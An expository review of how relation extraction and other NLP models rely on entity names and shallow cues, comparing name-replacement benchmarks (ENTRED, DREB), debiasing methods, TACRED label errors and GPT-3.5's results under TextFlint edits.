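A relation extraction model can often score well using little besides the two names in a sentence. In "Steve Jobs founded Apple in a garage", an example from *Rethinking Relation Extraction* by He, Chu and colleagues (2025), the word "founded" states the relation. A model may rely on that word, or it may have learned in training to link Jobs and Apple as founder and company. Either way, it gets the right answer, so its score on unaltered test sentences can't reveal entity bias, which is reliance on the names instead of the context.

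Tests of relation extraction can change the names in a sentence or the words around them. For example, changing "Steve Jobs founded Apple" to "Steve Jobs returned to Apple in 1997" keeps the names but removes the founding relation.

### What the names give away

The partial-input baseline for this task hides every word except the names. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, applied it to IRE, a RoBERTa model that also receives the type of each name, such as person or organization. They compared the model's prediction from the whole sentence with its prediction from the names alone. For items that IRE had labelled as a job title, an employer or an origin, the two predictions agreed more than half the time. For more than 80% of these items, the original prediction was among the model's top two predictions from the names alone.

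Wang and colleagues compared the model's two predictions with each other, not with the correct label, so the same wrong answer given twice counted as agreement. They also reported results for only three of the 41 relations. He and colleagues cite this result as evidence that names alone are enough to predict over half of TACRED correctly, but it doesn't show that.

*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same first author, comes closer. It compares names-only predictions with the correct labels, using LUKE, a language model whose pretraining covers names as well as ordinary words, and reports a match for more than 70% of the instances. Whether that is high depends on how "no relation" was counted, because a program that always gives that answer is right for 79.5% of TACRED.

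The baseline also doesn't separate the effect of names from the effect of their types. If the subject is a person and the object is a job title, hardly any relation except "title" fits, whoever the person is. The 2023 experiments separate these effects. IRE scored 74.6 F1 on TACRED with names and types, 60.9 when a type marker replaced each name, and 22.0 when the marker left out the type as well. The types therefore account for most of what the two marked phrases add to this model's score.

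Names can still lead IRE to predict the wrong relation in some sentences. In one TACRED item, a woman called Bibi refuses her fellow farmhands' demand that she convert to Islam. The correct label for the relation between Bibi and Islam is "no relation", but IRE predicted "religion", as it did when given only the two names.

To correct such errors, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to subtract what the names suggest. Their method, CoRE, computes a new score for each relation:

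Y(final) = Y(whole sentence) − λ₁ · Y(names only) − λ₂ · Y(empty input)

The last term is the model's preference for some labels regardless of the input. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a search on validation data. CoRE raised LUKE's F1 on TACRED from 72.7 to 74.6.

Wang and colleagues also made a harder test by keeping only the items for which the names-only prediction is wrong. On these, LUKE's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the separate relations, was 51.9 without CoRE and 69.3 with it. LUKE with CoRE scored only 61.7 on the full test set, so the selection of hard items probably helped it. CoRE lowers the score of whatever label the names suggest, and the filter has removed every item on which that label is right. Another flaw, pointed out by He and colleagues, is that the filter removes many items labelled "no relation", so a model can raise its score by predicting relations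 more often.

### Replacing the names

For their 2023 benchmark, ENTRED, Wang and colleagues collected the names of 902,007 people and 24,933 organizations from Wikipedia. A program replaces the name of each person or organization with a random name of the same type and leaves places, dates and job titles unchanged.

One TACRED sentence mentions "Kercher's mother, Arline Kercher", and LUKE correctly identified the two as parent and child. After the names were replaced, the phrase became "Matti Koistinen's mother, Sanju Yadav", and LUKE answered "no relation". The change removed a useful clue, the shared surname, but kept the word "mother". The example also shows that a random name of the right type can clash with the rest of the sentence. Matti is a man's name, but the sentence later mentions the mother's daughter.

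After the first replacement, the program collects the items that the model still gets right, replaces their names again, and repeats this up to 200 times. ENTRED is therefore the product of an adversarial search, although each name is random. For example, a model that fails on 1% of random name pairs would be right 99% of the time after a single replacement, but its chance of being right on all of 200 independent replacements would be about 13% (0.99 to the 200th power).

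He and colleagues choose names differently for their benchmark, DREB, which they built from TACRED and two relabelled versions of it, TACREV and Re-TACRED. For each test sentence, a program generates several versions with names of the same type from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A network that has learned to predict relations from names alone then favours the names that give the least away. From the remaining versions, the program takes the one with the lowest perplexity according to GPT-2, an early language model:

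log PPL = −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of words, and each term is the probability GPT-2 assigns to a word given the words before it. Perplexity is low when GPT-2 assigns high probabilities to a sentence's words, so this step favours natural combinations. Every item keeps its label, so "no relation" is as common in DREB as in the original test set. The selection doesn't involve the model under test, so all models are tested on the same sentences.

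Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, replaced names in TACRED with names from Wikipedia that don't occur in the training set. The table gives F1 scores for all three tests:

| Test | Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTRED | LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| ENTRED | IRE | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| DREB, TACRED | LUKE | 70.82 | 44.40 |
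| DREB, TACRED | IRE | 71.27 | 50.94 |
| DREB, TACREV | LUKE | 80.16 | 50.60 |
| DREB, TACREV | IRE | 79.36 | 57.20 |
| DREB, Re-TACRED | LUKE | 88.92 | 39.40 |
| DREB, Re-TACRED | IRE | 87.43 | 46.25 |
| Mensah and colleagues, TACRED | LUKE | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Mensah and colleagues, TACRED | RoBERTa | 70.8 | 61.5 |

LUKE's relative drop on ENTRED is 38%, although Wang and colleagues report 44%. The drop is 37% on DREB's version of TACRED, but only 10% in the test by Mensah and colleagues. The three groups set up LUKE somewhat differently, but the choice of names probably explains more of the difference. If Mensah and colleagues replaced each name only once, their result shows how LUKE performs on ordinary unfamiliar names. ENTRED instead favours searching for a name that makes the model fail, and DREB deliberately uses uninformative names. The 10% drop is therefore probably the better starting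 point for predicting performance on next year's news.

The worst result is LUKE's on Re-TACRED, where it lost 56% of its clean score. Its clean score was much higher there than on the other two versions of the dataset, but its score on the robustness test was lower. He and colleagues do not explain why. Re-TACRED defines some relations differently, which makes the scores hard to compare, but correcting the training labels evidently did not stop LUKE from relying on names.

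LUKE's score fell less on other kinds of text. Mensah and colleagues measured a drop from 75.0 to 73.4 on REFinD, a set of financial documents, and from 56.9 to 51.8 on biomedical abstracts. REFinD's labels may explain its small drop. Many of them, such as the date an organization was formed, fit only one combination of entity types, and replacing an entity with another of the same type leaves that clue in place.

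On ENTRED, IRE did better without the entity names, scoring 49.3 when it saw them and 61.3 when it saw only their types. CoRE also helped on ENTRED, raising LUKE's score from 45.0 to 61.7, but on DREB's version of TACRED it raised the score only from 44.40 to 47.87. This is probably because ENTRED's search ends on names that suggest a wrong relation, and CoRE can subtract that bias. DREB's names suggest as little as possible, so CoRE has less bias to subtract.

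### Training a model on swapped names

He and colleagues also propose a training method, MixDebias, that does much better on DREB. For each training sentence, it minimizes this loss:

L = −(1 − b) log p + (β/2) · [D(P‖P′) + D(P′‖P)], where b = p − λc

The first part adjusts how much each sentence counts. The model gives the correct relation the probability p when it sees the whole sentence and c when it sees the context without the names. If p is high and c is low, the model must be relying mostly on the names, so b is high and the sentence's weight, 1 − b, is low. With λ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the weight is 0.28 if c is 0.9 and 0.12 if c is 0.1.

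The second part penalizes the model for changing its answer when the names change. A program swaps the names in the training sentence for others of the same type from the training set. P and P′ are the model's probabilities for all relations before and after the swap. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖P′) = Σ P log(P/P′), which is zero if P and P′ are identical and grows as they differ more. If the model gives the correct relation a probability of 90% with the old names and 50% with the new ones, and the rest goes to one other relation, the average of D(P‖P′) and D(P′‖P) is 0.44. The setting β determines how heavily this average counts.

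MixDebias raised LUKE's F1 on DREB from 44.40 to 62.44 for TACRED and from 39.40 to 77.71 for Re-TACRED. IRE recovered more, reaching 70.02 for TACRED and 82.17 for Re-TACRED. LUKE lost about one point on the original test sets.

In He and colleagues' results, the swapped names account for nearly all of the recovery, although the researchers describe the two parts as mostly complementary. Without the swapped names, LUKE fell to 45.77 and 39.72, close to its scores before any special training. Without the weighting, it scored 62.06 and 78.26.

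The training and the test both change the names, so a high DREB score shows that the model no longer reacts much to names. The model might still be misreading the sentence. For example, it could ignore the names, check that their types fit, look for a word such as "born", and answer without working out who was born.

### The right types but the wrong pair

*Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) tests whether models extract a relation just because the sentence mentions it and the entities are of the right types. For example, from "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", a model should extract 1561 as Ed's date of birth but not as John's. A model that uses this shortcut extracts both, because each pair consists of a person and a year and the sentence mentions a birth.

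A model trained on TACRED can learn to detect an event without learning which entities it involves, because only 3.46% of the dataset's sentences contain entity pairs with different labels. The sampling also favoured pairs that were likely to be related, so "no relation" mostly appears in sentences that mention no relevant event.

Models sometimes predict a relation from the entity types alone. In TACRED, the only relation between a person and a religion is "religion". Rosenman and colleagues ran a RoBERTa classifier on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that contain a person and a religion, and it predicted that relation for 38% of them. They read 100 of these predictions and found that 42 were wrong. Bibi's refusal to convert is a similar case.

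For the challenge set, they ran a SpanBERT classifier over Wikipedia and looked for sentences in which it had assigned the same relation to at least two pairs. Usually, at least one of those answers is wrong. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of them judged by hand whether the relation held for each pair. The result is 10,844 pairs from 3,000 natural sentences. They then tested four classifiers trained on TACRED and three question-answering models trained on SQuAD 2.0. The last three columns give accuracy on the challenge set, in percent:

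| Model | TACRED F1 | Relation holds | Relation doesn't hold | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 70.8 | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| BERT | 67.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| KnowBERT | 71.5 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 71.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 |
| SpanBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| ALBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 75.3 |

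SpanBERT's 42.5% makes it look weaker than it is, because the sentences in the set were chosen based on its own suspicious answers. The other three classifiers, which provide fairer evidence, wrongly accepted 35% to 37% of the pairs for which the relation doesn't hold. The accuracies imply that the relation holds for about 44% of the pairs, so a program that rejected every pair would score about 56% overall, not far below BERT's 67.1%. BERT was similarly accurate on pairs for which the relation holds and pairs for which it doesn't, so the evidence that it relies on the shortcut is weaker than for KnowBERT and RoBERTa.

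Rosenman and colleagues turned each pair into two questions for a question-answering model, such as "Who founded FB?" and "What did Mark found?" The relation counts as present if the model answers either question with the right name. They conclude that question-answering models pay more attention to who took part in an event. The BERT results don't support this very well. Compared with the classifier, the question-answering version gained 6 points on pairs without the relation and lost 7 on pairs with it, as would happen if it rejected the relation more often. SpanBERT gained more, but its gain is measured from the score that the selection had lowered.

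Training on half of the challenge set made a clearer difference. On the other half, RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs without the relation rose from 68.0% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on the remaining pairs fell by only 2 points. KnowBERT improved from 62.5% to 82.7%. Both models' TACRED scores barely changed, so testing on TACRED alone would not have revealed the problem or the improvement. But both halves come from the same search over Wikipedia, so the gains may be smaller on sentences found in another way.

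### New names throughout a document

In document-level relation extraction, the model receives a whole document and must find every relation between every pair of entities in it. This includes entities mentioned in different sentences, such as a band and its record label. DocRED, the standard dataset, uses Wikipedia texts with about 20 entities each and has 96 relation types.

A tester who changes names here has to change them consistently, and the broad types of TACRED are too coarse. A record label and a football club are both organizations, but only one of them can release a song. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, handle this in four steps:

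1. They link each entity to its entry in Wikidata.
2. They look up its exact type there. Westlife, for instance, is a boy band.
3. They collect other entries of the same type that have at least as many alternative names as the document uses for the original.
4. They pick one at random and replace each alternative name separately, so "Sony Music" becomes "Matador Records" and "Sony" becomes "Matador".

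Meng and colleagues made five versions of each document, changing over 92% of the entities and using simple rules to produce new dates and numbers. They tested three fine-tuned models, each with BERT and with RoBERTa, on DocRED and on Re-DocRED, a later version that adds relations the first annotators missed. F1 fell by 21% to 31%, with the best model dropping from 79.3 to 57.0 on Re-DocRED.

The models mostly failed by missing relations rather than by inventing them. On Re-DocRED, the precision of DocuNet, one of the three models, fell only from 84.2% to 82.1%, but its recall fell from 64.9% to 36.5%. F1 alone would not show this difference. In a database built from DocuNet's output, the entries would be about as reliable as before, but nearly half of the correct ones it found before would be missing.

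F1 fell most for relations that cross sentences. DocuNet's F1 fell by 23% for entity pairs that appear together in some sentence and by 40% for pairs that never do. F1 also fell more on documents with more entities. For one BERT model, each additional entity lowered F1 by 0.24 points with the original names and by 0.69 with the new ones. The models seem to rely on names most when they have to combine several statements.

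Some of the drop may occur because the new names are rarer. In Re-DocRED's test set, 27.3% of the original mentions also appear in the training set, compared with 6.9% of the replacements, and the new entities are much less well known. A model can therefore rely less on patterns learned in fine-tuning and on information about the entities from pretraining. Replacing famous names with other famous names would help separate these effects.

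### How much of the error was TACRED's own

ENTRED and DREB inherit their labels from TACRED, many of which are wrong. Crowdworkers chose each label from a short list of relations that fit the types of the two names. TACRED's creators checked 300 random examples and found 93.3% of them correct. But *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) describes the crowdworkers' agreement on 761 pairs as moderate, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

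Alt and colleagues asked trained annotators to check the 5,000 development and test examples that were hardest for models. According to the summary in *Modeling Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Features for Relation Extraction* (2022), more than half needed a new label, and label errors lowered the models' F1 scores by 8 points. The error rate of the whole dataset must be lower than half, because examples that many models get "wrong" are more likely to be mislabeled.

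Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had the entire TACRED dataset annotated again and found 23.9% of the labels incorrect, or about 25,000 examples, compared with 6.7% in the original check. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the new annotation also refined the definitions of some relations, so a label can be wrong under the new definition but right under the old one. Re-TACRED also has almost 15,000 fewer examples than TACRED.

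Label errors in TACRED lowered LUKE's measured performance. In 2022 experiments by Wang and colleagues, LUKE scored 72.7 F1 on TACRED and 80.6 on TACREV, the version corrected by Alt and colleagues. Both versions have the same training set, so the 7.9-point gain comes from better labels in the test set. Label errors therefore accounted for about 29% of the 27.3 points between LUKE's TACRED score and a perfect score. LUKE reached 90.3 on Re-TACRED, but part of that gain comes from training on corrected labels and from changes to the relations.

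Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that more than 10% of TACRED's test instances mark the wrong words as entities or give entities the wrong type. For example, "his" is labeled as an organization in one instance, and Bank of America as a person in another. Replacing names according to these wrong types would produce nonsense, so the researchers removed these instances from ENTRED.

Bad labels don't explain the losses on replaced names, because the losses didn't shrink when the labels were corrected. On DREB, LUKE lost 37% of its F1 with both TACRED's original labels and TACREV's corrected ones.

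### Relations that prompted models invent

Nearly all of these results, including those from 2025, are for fine-tuned models. Meng and colleagues also tested two prompted models, with worked examples in the prompt, and the new names lowered these models' scores too. But prompted models can already do poorly on the original text, because they have to recognize that most entity pairs have no relation.

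In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested relation extraction on abstracts of papers about language technology. Their dataset labels each pair of entities with one of nine relations, such as "used for" and "part of", or as "irrelevant" if none applies. Of the 15,575 pairs, 14,048 (90%) are irrelevant. They gave GPT-5 mini, the lightweight version of the 2025 model GPT-5, a prompt with examples and instructions to reason step by step. Averaged over all ten labels, its recall was 63.8% but its precision was only 20.6%.

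The model's accuracy was 56.7%, so it got about 6,740 pairs wrong. Only 1,527 pairs have a relation, so at least 5,200 of the errors must be on pairs that have none. The model therefore predicted a relation for at least 37% of the pairs without one, and for up to 48% if all its errors were of this kind. A fine-tuned SciBERT, a small model pretrained on scientific text, did so for about 2%.

The prompt may have encouraged this because it included examples of every relation type, which made relations far more common in the examples than in the test. Not every invented relation is clearly an error, though. In one sentence, a planning algorithm transforms a logical expression into "efficient query optimization". The annotators labelled the algorithm and the optimization as unrelated, while a fine-tuned model answered "used for". Many readers would agree with the model's answer. Fine-tuned models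 can learn from thousands of examples which pairs the annotators counted as related, but a prompted model has only the instructions and a few examples.

A long list of labels could make the task harder still, since TACRED has 42 and DocRED more than twice as many. Zhang and Zhang shortened the list by having SciBERT choose the three most likely labels for each pair and giving GPT-5 mini only those. Its accuracy rose to 66.7% and its macro-F1 from 23.8 to 29.7. But the shortlist also passed on what SciBERT had learned from the training data, so the gain doesn't show that the length of the list was the problem. A shortlist can also hurt performance, because a model can't choose the right label if SciBERT has left it out. The shortlist lowered macro-F1 from 70.1 to 57.5 for a version of the language model T5 that Zhang and Zhang had fine-tuned on full papers. A cleaner test would vary the number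 of wrong labels and always keep the right one.

Strict scoring can mark correct answers wrong, as it does in question answering. A program that compares strings would reject "founder" if the reference label is "founded by". If the model must also find the names, the program would reject "Apple Inc." when the reference is "Apple". Testers can avoid part of this problem by marking the two names in advance and having the model pick a numbered label.

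## What happens when the same model takes all four kinds of test?

Most of the results so far come from studies of a single task, so they can't show whether a model that ignores distractors in a passage also ignores them in a film review. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) gave one prompted model tests for all four tasks. The model was text-davinci-003, the most advanced version of GPT-3.5 at the time. The scores are from March 2023 and are now outdated, but they allow a comparison of performance drops across the four tasks, although several of those drops are misleading.

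### The toolkit

Chen and colleagues took their edits from TextFlint, the 2021 toolkit by Gui and colleagues. It offers 20 general edits, such as typing errors, and 60 edits written for particular tasks. Gui and colleagues applied them to 24 datasets for 12 tasks, which produced 6,903 test sets, and ran 95 models on these. Almost all of the models scored much lower than on the originals. The following edits matter for the four tasks:

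| Task | Name in TextFlint | What the edit does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | AddSentDiverse | Adds a distractor sentence to the passage, as AddSent does | Stays |
| Question answering | ModifyPos | Moves the answer to another position in the passage | Stays |
| Natural language inference | AddSent | Adds an irrelevant sentence | Stays |
| Natural language inference | NumWord | Replaces a number with a different one | Can change |
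| Natural language inference | SwapAnt | Replaces a word with its antonym | Changes |
| Sentiment, IMDB | AddSum | Adds a summary of a film or person the review mentions | Stays |
| Sentiment, IMDB | SwapSpecialEnt | Replaces a film title or a person's name | Stays |
| Sentiment, IMDB | DoubleDenial | Turns "I love" into "I don't hate" | Stays |
| Sentiment, SemEval | RevTgt | Reverses the opinion on the target aspect | Changes |
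| Sentiment, SemEval | RevNon | Reverses the opinions on the other aspects | Stays |
| Sentiment, SemEval | AddDiff | Adds aspects with the opposite sentiment | Stays |
| Relation extraction | InsertClause | Adds a clause about someone or something in the sentence | Stays |
| Relation extraction | SwapEnt | Replaces the names, for instance with rare ones | Stays |
| Relation extraction | SwapTriplePos | Rewrites the sentence so that subject and object trade places | Stays |

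For each edit and task, three native speakers rated 100 pairs of original and edited texts for plausibility and grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. In relation extraction, inserting a clause barely changed the grammar rating, which was 3.89 before and 3.95 after. In SQuAD passages, errors like those made by scanning software lowered it from 3.76 to 3.41. The raters did not check whether the labels were still correct, so an edited text can score well even if its label is now wrong.

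TextFlint can also select part of a test set without editing anything. On mismatched MNLI, eight fine-tuned models averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth of the items and 85.3% on the longest. Edits lowered scores far more. Changing numbers took the same models from 86.0% to 50.6%, and substituting antonyms took them from 88.6% to 65.3%. Combining edits added little to the drop. Substituting synonyms lowered scores by 6.5 points on its own, but by only 2.3 more once the numbers had changed, presumably because both edits caused errors on many of the same items.

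One of the general edits replaces every personal name with a woman's name. Gui and colleagues found that this edit lowered accuracy on natural language inference by roughly 10%, and they suspect that women's names were rare in the training data. However, on unedited MNLI pairs the models did slightly better on text with female pronouns (88.0%) than on text with male pronouns (86.0%). The loss may therefore come from replacing the names, whatever the gender of the new ones. Repeating the test with men's names of similar rarity would settle the question.

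### GPT-3.5 on the four tasks

Chen and colleagues used 66 of these edits on 21 datasets, with 115,715 test items in all. The datasets cover nine tasks, including the four discussed here. For each dataset they collected many prompts, kept the three that worked best, and reported the average score. They ran each prompt with no examples, with one, and with three. All figures in the table are accuracy in percent unless marked as F1:

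| Dataset and edit | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, three examples | BERT | Another fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1), distractor added | 66.84 → 55.59 | 89.64 → 68.04 | 87.09 → 32.47 | DeBERTa: 93.69 → 46.44 |
| MNLI matched, irrelevant sentence added | 64.26 → 34.04 | 72.07 → 41.02 | 84.39 → 55.32 | DeBERTa: 91.60 → 71.68 |
| IMDB, summary of a person added | 91.59 → 89.62 | 86.22 → 82.88 | 95.27 → 94.39 | DistilBERT: 92.35 → 86.30 |
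| SemEval laptops, other aspects reversed | 82.43 → 39.61 | 85.08 → 55.59 | 85.77 → 43.51 | LCF-BERT: 82.85 → 56.90 |
| SemEval laptops, target reversed | 83.62 → 47.04 | 85.98 → 59.14 | 83.69 → 46.14 | LCF-BERT: 81.97 → 48.93 |
| TACRED (F1), clause inserted | 20.37 → 18.76 | 22.01 → 20.89 | 68.01 → 50.95 | SpanBERT: 70.81 → 55.79 |

The models in the last column are relatives of BERT, and the IMDB row uses a larger version of BERT than the other rows.

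Compared with the fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 did best on question answering. With three examples in the prompt, it scored higher on passages with a distractor than any of the seven fine-tuned models, although four of them scored higher on clean passages. The best of the seven, LUKE, fell from 95.2 to 57.5 F1. GPT-3.5's training may have rewarded word matching less than fine-tuning on SQuAD 1.1 does, though nobody outside OpenAI can check its training data.

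The two GPT-3.5 columns for SQuAD also show why a small drop does not prove robustness. Without examples, the model lost 11 points when the distractor was added, ending at 56. With three examples, it lost 22 points but still ended higher, at 68. The examples probably taught it mainly the answer format. Its exact match on the original passages rose from 42.8% to 77.9%, as one would expect if it had switched from full sentences to short phrases. An answer that already loses credit for extra words loses fewer points when it becomes wrong.

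Chen and colleagues applied the same edits to SQuAD 2.0, but the results are weak evidence of how well the model abstains. None of the zero-shot prompts for that dataset mentions that a question may have no answer.

### The same loss from a different starting point

On matched MNLI, adding an irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-3.5's score by 30 points, to 34%, and BERT's by 29 points, to 55%. Guessing would be expected to score 33%, so GPT-3.5 lost nearly all of its advantage over chance, and BERT lost a little over half.

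On SNLI, GPT-3.5 scored 34.1% after the same edit when the prompt included no examples, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 points across the three prompts. About 34% of SNLI's test items have the most frequent label, so a score this close to 34% under every prompt suggests that the model gave almost every pair the same answer. That answer may have been "neutral", since Naik and colleagues' models predicted that label more often when a tautology was added to the hypothesis.

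The added sentence probably didn't change most of the correct labels. After fine-tuning, ALBERT, another relative of BERT, still predicted the original labels for 79.7% of the edited MNLI items, which would be hard to explain if many of those labels had become wrong.

The study's abstract gives the worst loss in natural language inference as 35.74%. This is the drop in percentage points, from 73.66% to 37.92% on mismatched MNLI with three examples. The relative drop was 49%.

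The size of a drop can be misleading when a model starts with low accuracy. An older model, text-davinci-001, could barely do matched MNLI even without the irrelevant sentence. Its accuracy was 42.2%, only about 9 points above chance, and adding the sentence lowered it by 5.5 points. Ranking OpenAI's models by their drops would therefore make them look less robust from one version to the next.

### The small drop on TACRED

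The same effect explains the most surprising row of the table. When a clause was inserted, GPT-3.5's F1 on TACRED fell by 8%, or 1.6 points, while BERT's fell by 25%. But BERT's score after the edit was still more than twice GPT-3.5's score before it. GPT-3.5's loss is also close to the standard deviation between prompts, which was 1.3 points on the original sentences.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT models can't yet handle a task that requires so much understanding. Another explanation is that GPT-3.5 found relations where there were none, as GPT-5 mini did in Zhang and Zhang's 2026 test. Suppose a model names a relation for each of 1,000 sentences, of which only 205 state one, the same proportion as in TACRED. If the model picks the right relation for 60% of those 205, it gets 123 right, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 12.3%. Its F1 is then 20.4, almost exactly GPT-3.5's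 score. A model could therefore recognize most relations and still score this low. Separate figures for precision and recall would be needed to tell which explanation is correct.

Results for single relations show the same pattern. On 28 sentences that state a person's age, GPT-3.5 scored 96.4 without examples, and 100 after the program had rearranged the sentences. Chen and colleagues attribute these high scores to the fixed form of such sentences. On 251 sentences that link an employee to an employer, GPT-3.5 scored only 6.5, and 16.4 after the rearrangement. BERT scored 91.8 on the same 251 sentences before the rearrangement and 78.3 after it.

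GPT-3.5 could probably tell that someone worked for a company, and the labels may be part of the problem. The list in the prompt offers both "person and employee of" and "organization and top members or employees", and a reader without training examples could easily choose the wrong one. Whatever the cause, GPT-3.5's score on these sentences more than doubled after an edit that should not have mattered, so it was hardly robust to the edit, and a report that listed only drops in score would miss this.

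### Names that the model may never see

SpanBERT's results on TACRED are also odd. Its F1 was 70.81 on the original sentences and exactly 70.81 after each of the three edits that replace names. BERT's F1 fell from 68.01 to between 48.66 and 61.91 on the same edits.

The names probably never reach this version of SpanBERT. If they did, the model would change at least a few of its answers on 15,509 sentences, and those changes would be unlikely to cancel out to the second decimal three times. If the input was prepared with type markers, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2017 experiments, "Kirkaldy" and any other person's name become the same marker, so replacing one with another leaves the model's input unchanged. Chen and colleagues do not explain the unchanged score, so this is an inference, but it fits the results of the edits that change parts of the sentence a type marker doesn't hide. Inserting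 a clause lowered SpanBERT's score to 55.79, and rearranging the sentences about employees lowered the score on those sentences from 93.14 to 77.78.

A system that hides names is unaffected by entity bias, which may be what its users want. But its unchanged score doesn't measure how well the underlying model would handle unfamiliar names. Before calling a model robust, a tester should check that the original and edited inputs still differ after all preprocessing.

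### Two tests called sentiment analysis

The abstract reports a drop of up to 43.59% for sentiment analysis. The drop closest to that figure is 43.65 points, from 91.58% to 47.93%, on SemEval restaurant reviews in which the opinions on other aspects had been reversed. On IMDB film reviews, GPT-3.5 lost at most two points under any of the five edits when given no examples.

The IMDB edits are mild and preserve the label. An added summary contains no opinion of the film, a new film title replaces words that shouldn't affect the sentiment, and long reviews repeat their opinion. In the SemEval test, the model must connect each opinion with the right aspect, often within one sentence. The difference between a 2-point loss and a 43-point loss therefore comes more from what each test requires than from sentiment analysis itself.

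Examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5 more robust in aspect-based sentiment analysis. When the sentiment toward the other aspects was reversed, three examples reduced its loss from 43 to 29 points on laptop reviews and from 44 to 22 on restaurant reviews. Examples helped more when the program added new aspects to restaurant reviews. The zero-shot score fell from 89.5% to 55.3%, while the score with three examples fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%. The 55.3% is an average with a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts, and it is low partly because some prompts didn't make the task clear.

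On IMDB, adding examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on unedited reviews. With the best prompt, accuracy was 92.5% without examples, 88.7% with three and 84.5% with nine, although the last figure comes from a sample of 1,000 reviews. That 8-point drop is four times the largest loss that any edit caused without examples. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 increasingly answered "neutral", which isn't one of the two labels, and they suspect that it had seen sentiment data with three labels during training.

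### Scores that rise after an edit

Replacing a word with its antonym raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on matched MNLI from 70.1% to 79.0%. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-3.5 is much more robust than the fine-tuned models, whose accuracy fell. But an antonym usually turns an entailment into a contradiction, so the rise may only show that the model tends to predict contradiction over entailment.

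The scores with examples in the prompt support this reading:

| Model | Before antonym swap | After antonym swap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 70.1 | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 93.4 | 72.9 | 83.1 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 98.7 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| text-davinci-001, one example | 98.2 | 4.4 | 51.3 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 78.9 | 85.7 |

The example in the one-shot prompt was an entailment. Adding it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 23 points on the original pairs and lowered it by 6 points on the edited ones, as one would expect if the example made the model answer "entailment" more often.

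The most extreme case is text-davinci-001. It scored about 40% on ordinary MNLI items. In the antonym test, it got 98.2% of the original items right but only 4.4% of the edited versions. A model that answers "entailment" to nearly everything would produce these figures if all the originals are entailments and all the edited pairs are contradictions. Chen and colleagues describe every label being reversed in this way, but for a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

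Averaging the two scores removes most of the advantage a model can get from favoring one label. On this average, GPT-3.5 without examples did worse than DeBERTa, although its score rose and DeBERTa's fell. With three examples, GPT-3.5 did better than DeBERTa, although its score fell by 16 points. On SNLI, by contrast, BERT rose from 91.6% to 94.8% after the antonym swap, while GPT-3.5 with three examples fell from 94.7% to 45.4%. BERT's rise probably doesn't mean that it understands the sentences with antonyms better than the originals.

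The evidence for a special weakness with numbers is also mixed. Chen and colleagues list "number sensitivity" among GPT-3.5's problems and say it is more sensitive than fine-tuned models. On matched MNLI without examples, however, GPT-3.5 lost 16.5 points when numbers were changed, while four fine-tuned models lost 34 to 43. All five ended near 50%. On mismatched MNLI with one example, GPT-3.5 ended lower than the fine-tuned models, at 28.5%, but it had also started lower. Its loss of 43 points was within their range of 36 to 45.

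### Can one rank the tasks?

Any ranking of the tasks from robust to fragile would depend on the model. In the table of results, BERT's score fell most on question answering, by 55 points, while the score of GPT-3.5, when given no examples, fell most on aspect-based sentiment analysis of laptop reviews.

The ranking of the four tasks would depend even more on the edits. Moving the answer to another position in the SQuAD passage lowered GPT-3.5's score by 0.1 points and BERT's by 0.4. If this were the only edit for question answering, that task would look like the most robust of the four for BERT, but with the distractor it looks like the least robust. Most of TextFlint's damaging edits were each written for a single task, so they can't be used to compare tasks. The size of a drop is informative when two models take the same test from similar clean scores, but across tasks it mostly reflects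 how hard the edits made each test.

### The same edits for every task

FLUKE, the 2025 framework by Otmakhova and colleagues, avoids this problem because GPT-4o makes the edits, such as making a sentence passive or adding a negation, from almost the same instructions for every task. The researchers counted the characters inserted, deleted and replaced in each item and discarded items that had changed more than intended. For the classification tasks, human annotators then kept 70% to 90% of the items for most kinds of edit.

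Of the four tasks, FLUKE covers only sentiment analysis. Its other classification tasks are finding contradictions in a dialogue (which resembles natural language inference), finding names in a sentence (a step that comes before relation extraction), and deciding which person a pronoun refers to. It also includes mathematics problems and an instruction-following test.

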